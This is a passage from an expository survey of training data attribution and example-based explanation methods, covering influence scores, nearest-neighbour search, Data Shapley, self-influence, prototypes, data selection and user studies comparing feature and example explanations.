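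Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence or citations for it. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model may have learned them from a different document or produced them by combining patterns from many. The matching document may also quote a claim in order to reject it.

Exact matching also misses sources that the model has changed slightly. This is a particular problem for code, where a model may copy a function but rename its variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) describes a tool that uses a network's representations to find 100 candidates, then ranks them by the short character sequences they share with the query. It was tested on 100,000 pieces of code, with some of the variables and functions in the queries randomly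 renamed. The tool did about as well as comparing character sequences alone for fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4% better for fragments of 60 tokens or more. It also avoids comparing the query with the whole collection. Like OLMoTrace, it finds possible sources but can't establish that the model memorized them.

### Similar examples in place of influential ones

Searching for similar examples takes much less computation than calculating influence scores, so it would be convenient if both methods found the same examples. Researchers have compared them mainly on fact tracing, which means finding the training text from which a model learned a fact.

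Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned a language model on sentences labelled with the facts they state. They then asked about facts that the model knew only after this training. Each method's score for a question was 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so ranking it second scored 0.5. BM25 averaged 0.78, similarity in the network's layers 0.64 and TracIn 0.62. The two model-based methods together reached 0.68, still below BM25, even though they searched only a few hundred candidates that always included the correct sentences.

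Word matching had an advantage in this test because the questions and the sentences often used the same names. Akyürek and colleagues therefore built a second test from invented facts, in which the same thing could appear as "entity-4" or "IV-entity". On this test, TracIn scored 1.00, layer similarity 0.996 and BM25 0.88. The invented facts were also new to the model. With real facts, earlier training may already have taught the model most of the answer, leaving little for TracIn to detect.

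Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a much larger comparison, using a model with eight billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data. They measured how well TrackStar and two similarity methods found passages that state a fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and measured the average rise in the probability of the correct answer:

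| Method | Score for the first correct passage | Facts with a correct passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.69 | 85% | 0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 0.64 | 83% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.34 | 52% | 2.11% |

Text embeddings are representations from a separate network trained to place related texts close together. Both similarity methods were better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but worse at finding passages that change the model's predictions. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. Some of TrackStar's choices support an answer indirectly. For a question about a man's native language, its first result gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess.

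Retraining the model without certain sentences is a more direct test of where it learned a fact. In the experiment by Park and colleagues described earlier, accuracy fell by 34% without TRAK's top sentences, but by only 10% without BM25's and 12% without the sentences listed as stating the facts.

Park and colleagues found a similar gap for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, they removed 400 training examples, retrained the model and measured how much the similarity between the image and caption fell. Removing the examples TRAK had chosen lowered the similarity by 0.36, while removing the nearest neighbours in CLIP's own representation lowered it by 0.11. For one pair, the nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear that, by TRAK's estimate, had made the match worse.

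Similarity search is therefore a poor substitute for an influence method for finding the data that affect a model's behaviour. Chang and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, because more of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested attribution methods on more than facts. It used 35 language models, fine-tuned from seven base models on five datasets that included maths problems, computer code and reading comprehension. For each model, it compared how 12 methods scored 1,000 training documents. The methods were based on gradients, the model's internal numbers, text embeddings or shared words. Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from text embeddings.

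In another test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores for two documents to predict which of them another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families it rose above 65% only for shared words and text embeddings. They advise against replacing a method from one family with a method from another.

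Some pairs of gradient methods did well on this test although their rankings had almost no correlation. The test fits a separate rule for each query, and the rule may reverse the order, so two methods that often rank documents in opposite orders could still score well. This explanation is more likely than Schoenegger and Roth's, which is that two methods can disagree about the whole ranking and still agree about which of two documents matters more. A ranking consists of such pairwise choices, so two methods that agreed on 75% of pairs would have clearly correlated rankings.

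In the study, BM25 often matched documents because they used the same prompt template, such as an instruction to play a character, while the gradient and embedding methods more often matched similar tasks. This is a reason to distrust word overlap for this kind of training data. The study doesn't show which family of methods is right, because it didn't retrain any models without the top-ranked documents.

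### Showing real people's records

A neighbour may be somebody's private record, so showing a patient five similar earlier patients also reveals parts of five medical histories. Removing names may not be enough if the earlier patients can be identified by age, town and diagnosis. The risk is greatest for unusual cases, because few people resemble them. The diabetes data that Koh and Liang used contained only 24 children under ten, so a child's closest neighbours in age would come from a very small group.

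Text from public web pages is already available but may be hard to find, so the risk is different. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could make it easier to find personal information, copyrighted text and toxic text in the training data.

A hospital could instead show a summary, such as "70 of the 75 most similar patients recovered", or only the credibility of the prediction. This protects the records better, but users can no longer judge whether the neighbours are similar. Alternatively, the hospital could show the neighbours only to staff who already have access to the records, which would help a doctor or an engineer but not a patient who wants to question a decision.

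Someone may also ask the hospital to delete their record. If the model predicts only from neighbours in a fixed representation, deleting the record removes its entire effect. With deep k-nearest neighbours, the deleted record won't appear in future explanations, but the network's parameters still reflect it until the hospital retrains the network.

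## Training examples that describe a whole dataset

Influence scores and nearest neighbours usually explain one prediction at a time, but training examples can also describe a whole dataset. A hospital might ask how much each patient's record adds to its model's accuracy, or which records have the wrong diagnosis. It might also want a few representative records to show a new doctor.

### Data Shapley

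*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) measures each training point's contribution to the model's performance using the Shapley value, with training points as the players instead of features. The value v(S) of a set of points S is the performance, on separate validation data, of a model trained only on S. A point's Data Shapley value is the average change in v when the point is added to those before it, taken over all possible orderings of the training set. This value depends on the training method, the performance measure and the rest of the data, so it can differ greatly between models.

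Suppose Fit B has one validation point, (1, 2), and v(S) is the reduction in squared error there compared with having no data and predicting 0. The last two columns show what happens if the training data contain (3, 6) twice:

| Training point | Leave-one-out effect | Data Shapley | Leave-one-out, two copies of (3, 6) | Data Shapley, two copies of (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.03 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
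| (2, 2) | −0.12 | 0.95 | −0.04 | 0.70 |
| (3, 6) | 0.87 | 1.94 | 0.08 each | 1.26 each |

The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) have slightly harmful leave-one-out effects, because the line predicts better when either one is removed. Data Shapley gives each a value of nearly 1, because either point alone is much better than no data. A positive data value therefore doesn't mean that deleting the point would hurt the model.

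Adding a second copy of (3, 6) almost eliminates its leave-one-out effect, as with the duplicates earlier. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) points out that two copyright owners with nearly identical data would both score close to zero by this measure. The Data Shapley value falls much less, because each copy is added before the other in half of the orderings.

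But sharing credit this way rewards copying. The two copies are worth 2.51 together, more than the single original was, and the other two points lose value although they haven't changed. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that if someone copies the entire training set, the originals keep only half of their total value. Ghorbani and Zou don't propose paying people exactly the value calculated for their data.

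Computing exact values requires training a model on every subset of the data. Ghorbani and Zou instead put the points in random orders, add them one at a time and retrain after each addition. They stop each pass once performance is close to that of the model trained on all the data. Other methods change how much each subset counts. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) belongs to a family called semivalues, which need not add up to the model's total performance. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) averages a point's value over random datasets from the same source, so that the value depends less on which other points were collected.

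### An exact shortcut for nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour classifiers don't need to be retrained. AIhub's *What is my data worth* (2020) explains why with the simplest case, in which the model copies the label of the single nearest training point. For one validation example, v(S) is 1 if the nearest point in S has the correct label and 0 otherwise, so the other points in S don't affect v(S).

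Number the training points from the nearest, 1, to the farthest, N, and let a_i be 1 if point i has the correct label and 0 if not. The values are then

s_N = a_N / N

s_i = s_(i+1) + (a_i − a_(i+1)) / i

The farthest point determines the prediction only when it is added first, which happens in 1/N of the orders. Points i and i + 1 can contribute differently only if they are added before all of the i − 1 closer points, which is why the formula divides by i.

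If three points, ordered from nearest to farthest, have correct, wrong and correct labels, their values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. These add up to 1 because the full model is right. The leave-one-out effects are 1, 0 and 0, so they don't show that the second point has a wrong label.

*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) gives a computing time that grows roughly as N log N for N training points, most of it spent sorting the points by distance. The general formula requires training about 2^N models. With several validation examples, one adds up the values from each.

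### In-Run Data Shapley

People sometimes value training data by using nearest neighbours as a stand-in for a neural network. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that this values the data for a different training process. Retraining also has a problem, because it measures a point's average value over many possible models rather than its value to the one a company has.

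Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats every training step as a small game between the examples in that step's batch. Here v(S) is how far the validation loss would have fallen if the step had used only the examples in S. A single step changes the parameters very little, so a simple approximation gives the Shapley value directly:

value of z in one step ≈ η · g_valᵀ g_z − (η²/2) · g_zᵀ H Σ g_j

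Here η is the learning rate, g_val and g_z are the gradients of the loss on the validation example and on z, H is the curvature of the validation loss, and the sum covers the batch. Adding up an example's values from each step gives its value for the whole run. The first term alone is the ideal version of TracIn. The second term usually lowers an example's value when others in the batch push the parameters in the same direction, so duplicates share credit only when they are in the same batch and the calculation includes this term. The total doesn't show how the run would have gone without the example, because each step starts from parameters that the example may already have influenced.

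The first term adds almost no training time, but including the second roughly doubles it. Wang and colleagues tested both versions while training GPT-2 on the Pile, a large public text collection. When a validation text shared only its topic with a training passage, the full formula ranked that passage about 142nd out of 320,000. Influence functions ranked it 292nd and BM25 about 20,900th.

The developer must have the validation data before training starts, or save checkpoints and approximate the values later. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses this limit for Adam, a more widely used training procedure.

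### Self-influence and mislabelled records

Self-influence is a training point's effect on the model's prediction for that same point, so it needs no validation data. The influence function estimates how much the point's own loss would rise without it as

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where H is now the curvature of the training loss. For Fit B:

| Training point | Own squared error | After removing the point | Actual rise | Formula |
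|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| (2, 2) | 1.65 | 3.24 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| (3, 6) | 1.15 | 9.00 | 7.85 | 1.48 |

A high score means that the model would not have predicted this label from the rest of the data, as we would expect if the label were wrong. In Fit B, (3, 6) has by far the highest self-influence, although (2, 2) has the larger error. Checking the points with the largest errors can therefore miss wrong labels that the model has learned to fit.

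Koh and Liang tested this on a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% and simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects any wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions, this person found the flipped labels after checking fewer emails than someone who started with the highest training losses or checked at random.

Data Shapley can do the same job if the person checks the examples with the lowest values first. Ghorbani and Zou flipped 600 of 3,000 labels in a spam dataset and 100 of 1,000 in each of two image datasets. Data Shapley needed the fewest checks to find the flipped labels in all three. The leave-one-out effect on overall performance was useful for one of the models and little better than random checking for the other two.

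Random flips are an easy test because few similar examples share the same mistake. Real mistakes may repeat, for instance when one clinic always enters the wrong code, and a repeated mistake can be hard to detect because removing one copy leaves the others in the data. With two copies of (3, 6) in Fit B, removing one raises the squared error at that point by only 0.72, compared with 7.85 when there is a single copy.

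### Memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, apply the same idea to classifiers that differ from one training run to the next. An example's memorisation score is

P(correct on the example | trained with it) − P(correct on the example | trained without it)

They estimate it by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. A score near 1 means that networks predict an example's recorded label only if they were trained on that example.

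Mislabelled images score high, but so do correctly labelled images with nothing similar in the training data. The score can't distinguish them because it measures only whether the other examples support the label. Feldman and Zhang found that removing highly memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so many of them were useful. Rare cases also appear in the test data, and the network may have only one similar training example to learn from. A hospital should therefore have somebody check its high-scoring records before deleting any.

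### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, summarize a dataset with two sets of examples. Prototypes are typical records, and criticisms are records that the prototypes represent badly. The user first chooses a similarity k, which is near 1 for records that are alike and near 0 for records that are not. The prototypes are the set that minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between themselves and the data:

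MMD² = mean k(data, data) − 2 · mean k(data, prototypes) + mean k(prototypes, prototypes)

Each mean covers all pairs. The middle term favours prototypes that resemble many records, and the last one penalizes prototypes that resemble each other. In practice, a program adds prototypes one at a time, always taking the one that helps most. It then computes for every record

w(x) = mean k(x, data) − mean k(x, prototypes)

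and picks as criticisms the records where w is farthest from zero, with an extra term to keep them varied.

Suppose that, of ten patients, four have disease A, four have B and two have C, and k is 1 for patients with the same disease and 0 otherwise. The best two prototypes are one patient with A and one with B, which give an MMD² of 0.06. Then w is −0.1 for A and B and +0.2 for C, so the patients with C are the criticisms. If we add a patient with C as a third prototype, C makes up a third of the prototypes but only a fifth of the patients. Now w is −0.13 for C, which is still the farthest from zero, so the patients with C are still the criticisms. A criticism can therefore come from a group that the prototypes overrepresent as well as from one they leave out.

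This rule does not refer to a model, so if k compares raw inputs, the prototypes describe only the data and are the same for every model trained on it. That can be an advantage when comparing datasets. In *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025) use prototypes to show how two datasets differ, such as mammograms from different groups of patients, and argue that such differences need not depend on any model.

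The summary becomes a post hoc explanation if k compares a network's internal numbers instead of its raw inputs. Model A's eight inputs are all equally typical when compared as raw inputs. The hidden layer described earlier maps them to four points, two to each, so four prototypes represent all eight exactly. The prototypes show which inputs the network treats alike, but not which training records caused this.

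### Choosing training data by value

The points with the highest data values may not make a good small training set, even if those values measure contribution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove that without further assumptions, choosing between two sets by Data Shapley can be no better than guessing. In their example, three clients hold data for a model that must handle three kinds of case. If each client covers a different kind, each has a value of 1/3. If clients 1 and 2 both cover the same two kinds and client 3 covers the last, each value is again 1/3. Clients 1 and 2 together are as good as clients 1 and 3 in the first situation but worse in the second, and the two situations can't be told apart from the values.

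They also prove that the top values are the best choice when the data divide into good and bad points and replacing a bad point with a good one never hurts. The successes mostly fit this description:

- Ghorbani and Zou trained a skin-lesion classifier on images from a web search, many of them irrelevant or mislabelled. Dropping the images with negative values and giving more weight to valuable ones raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%.
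- For GPT-2, In-Run Data Shapley gave negative values to about 16% of the training passages. Without them, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss.
- *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025) simulates buying noisy data. Selection by estimated Data Shapley values reached the target accuracy with as little as 10% of the data, while random selection needed nearly all of it.

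On cleaner data, simple rules do better. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, selected only as many images as there were classes, then trained a simple classifier on features from an existing network. The table gives its accuracy and the number of classes among the selected images:

| Selection rule | CIFAR-10, 10 images | CIFAR-100, 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.1% (6.3 classes) | 26.5% (64.0 classes) |
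| Highest nearest-neighbour Shapley values | 43.3% (5.3) | 24.5% (60.3) |
| Same values, equal number from each class | 68.2% (10.0) | 36.3% (100.0) |
| Coverage | 77.9% (9.0) | 39.1% (76.7) |

The images with the highest values are similar and come from a few classes, so once one is in the set, the others add little. Coverage is more like choosing prototypes, because the goal is a set in which every available image has a close match. In another comparison, taking the most typical images of each class beat coverage by 8 to 17 percentage points on three of four datasets and tied on the fourth. These training sets were tiny, and the advantage of coverage over random selection shrinks with larger ones.

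Coverage fails badly on dirty data. When Bai and Zhi corrupted 30% of the CIFAR-100 images, 97% of the images that coverage selected were corrupted, and accuracy fell to 1%, compared with 16% for random selection. Accuracy was 39% when they discarded the less typical half of the images before applying coverage.

Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, explain why deleting low-valued points can also go wrong. If a group of n similar points contributes u in total, each member's Data Shapley value is u/n. Members of large groups therefore get low values, and deleting the lowest-valued points eventually removes the whole group. Better estimates don't solve this. On CIFAR-10, once more than half of the data was gone, choosing points by Data Banzhaf values from 10,000 trained models worked worse than using values from 1,000.

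Their alternative estimates each training point's effect on each validation example, then limits how much credit a selection can earn from any one of them. With 5% of the data left, the accuracies on three datasets were:

| Dataset | Random | Data Banzhaf | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5% | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| pol | 66.8% | 55.7% | 75.2% |
| nomao | 78.9% | 66.4% | 83.3% |

With its default settings, however, the method was no better than random selection on nomao when more of the data remained. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose a similar fix. They compute each training point's Shapley value separately for each validation example, and give less credit for helping examples that the selected data already serve well. Both methods replace the single score per point, which can't show that two points are redundant.

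*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods for language models on three tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts to training examples. No method was best on all three, and in some applications simpler alternatives, such as asking a language model to classify the examples, did as well or better. The attribution methods became much less accurate at finding toxic examples when the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests, which differ from the toxic examples only in the answer.

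## Features against examples in human and debugging tests

Most of the tests so far compare an explanation with the model or with the results of retraining. An explanation can pass them all and still not help the loan officer or engineer who reads it. User studies test directly whether explanations help people, and a few compare feature scores with training examples on the same task.

### What the studies measure

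Researchers usually measure one of three things:

- **Simulation:** how well people predict the model's output, either for a new input or for an altered version of one they have seen.
- **Decision accuracy:** how often people are right with the model's help. The best outcome is complementary performance, where the person and the model together beat either alone.
- **Appropriate reliance:** whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following a wrong prediction is called overreliance.

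People can have the same accuracy but differ in how much they overrely on a model. If a model is right in five of eight cases, someone who always follows it scores 62.5%. Someone who catches all three errors but also rejects three correct predictions gets the same score with no overreliance.

### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics simulate a model. The students predicted whether the model would classify a film review as positive, or a person's income as above $50,000. They judged the same cases first without explanations and then with them. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so knowing the correct answer didn't help.

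The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the five kinds of explanation. The first two columns group the answers by type of data, and the last two group them by type of test.

| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Several kinds combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

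Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 2 to 20 points for LIME and from 1 to 18 for prototypes. Five kinds of explanation and four groupings make twenty comparisons, so one of these results could easily be due to chance. The prototypes also came from a separate model that classifies each input by its closest prototype, so they weren't post hoc explanations. The students saw feature scores alongside them.

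In one case, LIME gave the students no indication that the prediction would change. It assigned weights below 0.04 to five words in a positive film review, on top of a baseline of 0.91. When three of those words were changed, the prediction became negative.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. The ratings therefore did not clearly indicate which explanations helped. People may rate an explanation highly because it sounds convincing, and a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction makes the mistake harder to catch.

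### Deciding with the model's help

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) asked 782 people whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. Each person judged 32 cases, first alone and then after seeing the model's prediction. Some saw no explanation, while others saw feature importance, feature contributions, nearest neighbours or counterfactuals. The effects differed greatly between the two tasks. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

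Chen, Liao and colleagues report in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (2023) that nearest neighbours supported appropriate reliance less well than feature explanations in Wang and Yin's study. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment. Thirteen people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and another 13 guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then saw the model's predictions, half of them with LIME scores and half with the two nearest training examples.

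With LIME, people did no better than on their own and followed more of the model's mistakes. The examples reduced overreliance, and people using them did better than people alone or the model alone. Copying the nearest examples' labels would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time.

Participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest some reasons. The highlighted words in a biography drew attention away from the rest of the text, and one person complained that the highlighting made them "think less". People could ignore the examples until they had formed their own view. They could also take it as a warning if the model had been wrong about a similar person.

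These results are tentative because the study had only 26 participants, most of them experienced in machine learning. The researchers also deliberately included many of the model's mistakes. The model was right on 62.5% of the chosen cases, compared with 75% to 81% on ordinary test data, so it was easier to outperform than it would be in normal use.

A larger study of loan decisions found no such advantage. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, divided 288 people among six conditions: no AI, AI predictions alone, and predictions with nearest neighbours, SHAP scores, if-then rules or counterfactuals. Counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.5 and SHAP by about 1.4, but neither result met the study's significance threshold. Nearest neighbours had no measurable effect. People found counterfactuals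 harder to understand than SHAP scores, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. Averaging the study's results for its eight loan applications gives these rates of agreement with the AI:

| AI's stated confidence | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 79% |
| Low | 57% | 72% |

Each figure covers only one to three applications, so the differences between right and wrong predictions may reflect those particular cases. Overall, people made the correct decision about 52% of the time, while always following the AI would have been correct 62.5% of the time.

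Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals increased reliance on the AI when it was right, but their statistical estimates fit better with a benefit when it was wrong. If wrong predictions are the reference category, as the estimates suggest, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right.

### Choosing better examples for non-experts

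The most similar examples may not be the best for revealing a mistake. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this on 98 people with no prior knowledge of Kannada, an Indian script. Participants saw 36 handwritten Kannada digits, half of them misclassified, each with three training examples of the predicted digit.

One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours. For the other group, the researchers used LIME and SAGE to find the parts of the image that matter for each digit. They then chose training examples close to the digit's typical shape in those parts. These examples were farther from the image being explained than ordinary neighbours, but closer to the typical digit.

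On a five-point scale of correctness, the second group rated the model's mistakes 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 in the first group. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Both groups rated correct predictions almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. An ordinary neighbour of a badly written digit may be badly written in the same way, which makes the wrong label look reasonable, whereas a typical example makes the mismatch easier to see. Both groups saw examples, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing them and doesn't show how much either helped.

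### Why the results conflict

The examples in these studies contained different information. Chen and colleagues showed each neighbour's true label as well as the model's prediction, so participants could see when the model had been wrong about a similar case. Cau and Spano showed only the model's predictions for the neighbours. This difference may explain much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues also showed the true labels only with the examples, not with the LIME scores. A fairer test would show both groups the same labels.

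The user's knowledge matters too. To find a mistake from feature scores, people need some idea of how much each feature should count. According to Cau and Spano, later work by Wang and Yin found that feature contributions met more of the goals for a good explanation when users knew something about the subject. Someone who can't read Kannada can still compare two shapes, but comparing a loan application with three others across eleven attributes is hard, and most participants in the loan study had little experience of such decisions.

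The share of wrong predictions also affects which explanation appears to help. Suppose an explanation makes people follow the model 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right in a share p of the cases, accuracy changes by

10 · (2p − 1) percentage points

This is a gain of 6.6 points when the model is right 83% of the time and 2.5 points when it is right 62.5% of the time, with no gain at 50%. An explanation that only persuades people to follow the model can therefore improve their decisions in ordinary use without helping them recognize its mistakes, so studies need to report reliance separately for right and wrong predictions.

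### Professional fraud analysts

The participants in most of these studies don't make such decisions for a living. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, worked with three professional fraud analysts and real online purchases. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. Two of the conditions were placebos, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

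| Information shown | Revenue lost through wrong decisions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and fraud score | 8.9% | 51 |
| Both, with Tree SHAP | 9.7% | 67 |
| Both, with TreeInterpreter, an older tree method | 10.0% | 66 |
| Both, with LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
| Both, with random features | 9.0% | 56 |
| Both, with irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 |

None of the real explanations led to significantly better decisions than the fraud score alone, and the two tree methods slowed the analysts down by 14 to 16 seconds. But the share of decisions the analysts said they were sure of rose by over 10 percentage points.

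In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, explanations improved accuracy. Half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later one, and every mistake counted equally. In the later experiment, missing a fraud counted more than blocking an honest customer, and mistakes on expensive purchases counted more than mistakes on cheaper ones.

Part of the slowdown may have come from unfamiliarity, since the analysts saw Tree SHAP first and the placebos last. The study also had only three participants, although they were all the analysts available for this work. The finding agrees with the larger fraud study described earlier, in which none of eight kinds of Shapley explanation reliably improved decisions. Neither study tested examples, but in interviews the analysts asked to see how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, which would combine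 the two kinds of explanation.

### Finding a shortcut the model has learned

Engineers use explanations to look for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Before asking people to find a specific fault, researchers can test whether people can use explanations to pick the better of two models. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted holiday rental prices, one trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. Participants had to say which model would be more accurate in practice. The New York model was the correct choice because the test listings were from New York.

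People chose the correct model 61.6% of the time with SHAP scores and 54.8% with random scores. On one version of the data, they chose correctly 60.2% of the time with random scores, even though those scores contained no information about the models. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants chose the model with the smaller error shown on screen. Without random scores for comparison, researchers might have credited the explanations with the whole improvement over guessing.

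People may also notice a warning but fail to act on it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) showed people saliency maps for image classifiers with various faults, including one that relied on the background. Most said this classifier's maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, yet they didn't reject it as clearly as the classifiers with other faults.

Finding a shortcut is even harder when nobody knows what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examined a bone-age model that had learned to associate a tag in the image with children before puberty. An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may have no reason to test images that contain it.

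Influential training examples could help by showing where the model learned the pattern, but the engineer still has to guess what the examples have in common. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, therefore add feature scores to the training examples. Their method, training-feature attribution, works as follows:

1. Choose a prediction to investigate, usually a mistake.
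2. Find the training examples with the most influence on it, or the most similar ones.
3. Score the words in those examples. One way is to take the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word's representation.
4. Highlight the top words, or count which ones appear most often across the examples.

Suppose a model has learned that exclamation marks make a tweet toxic. If it wrongly labels a tweet as toxic, the method can highlight the exclamation mark in an influential training tweet such as "shut up!".

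Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the method on two known shortcuts. In the first, a model classified film reviews partly by numerical ratings in the text, such as "8/10". The table shows how often a rating was among the top five words. In the second, a model predicted whether one sentence follows from another, and it tended to predict that it does when the sentences shared words. For this shortcut, the table shows how often the top word in a training example appeared in both sentences.

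| Method | Ratings in reviews | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 64% | Not applicable |
| Integrated gradients | 78% | Not applicable |
| Influential examples | 0% | 32% |
| Influential examples with gradients | 98% | 38% |
| Similar examples with integrated gradients | 53% | 81% |

Feature scores for the test sentences couldn't reveal the second shortcut, because every word in the second sentence also appeared in the first. Influential examples alone did badly, partly because the test treated all their words as equally important. Different combinations worked best for the two shortcuts, so an engineer who doesn't know the shortcut can't tell in advance which combination to use.

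The researchers then planted words in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students looked at ten misclassified reviews with each method and could try their own inputs on the model.

| Explanation | Planted words found | Average time | Inputs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes | 6.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes | 22.1 |
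| Influential examples with gradients | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes | 28.6 |

The students mostly gave up early when they had only influential examples. The combination did best, but nine people are too few for a precise estimate. The planted shortcuts were also single words, the kind that highlighting is best suited to reveal.

Whole examples can be more useful when the shortcut is a sentence pattern. For a model that answered yes-or-no questions, researchers noticed that the most influential examples often had the same form as the question, such as "Is X the same as Y?". They changed these questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should have reversed every answer. Only 23% of the answers changed, which confirmed the fault the examples had suggested.

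This approach needs test cases where the shortcut causes mistakes. If every test review's rating matches its verdict, the model will look accurate and nobody will have a reason to investigate.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, apply the same idea to images by linking a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this reveals harmful training examples that cause misclassifications, and shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution methods miss.

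Combining information about features and data can also help people fix a model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data and retrained it. One group saw statistics and quality problems in the data, another saw SHAP scores and decision rules, and a third saw both. The third group improved the model's accuracy significantly more than either of the others. The data explanations were summaries rather than individual training examples, so the experiment supports combining the two but doesn't test influence scores.

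### Language models in place of participants

Because user studies are slow and expensive, Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models could replace human participants. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies and measured how closely each model's results matched the human ones. For four of the studies, they did this by comparing how the models and people ranked the explanations.

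| Purpose of the explanation | Average correlation with human results |
|---|---|
| Encouraging people to watch a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Teaching people to make predictions | 0.71 |
| Helping people decide when to rely on a model | 0.67 |
| Helping people improve a model | 0.57 |
| Suggesting changes a rejected loan applicant would make | 0.51 |

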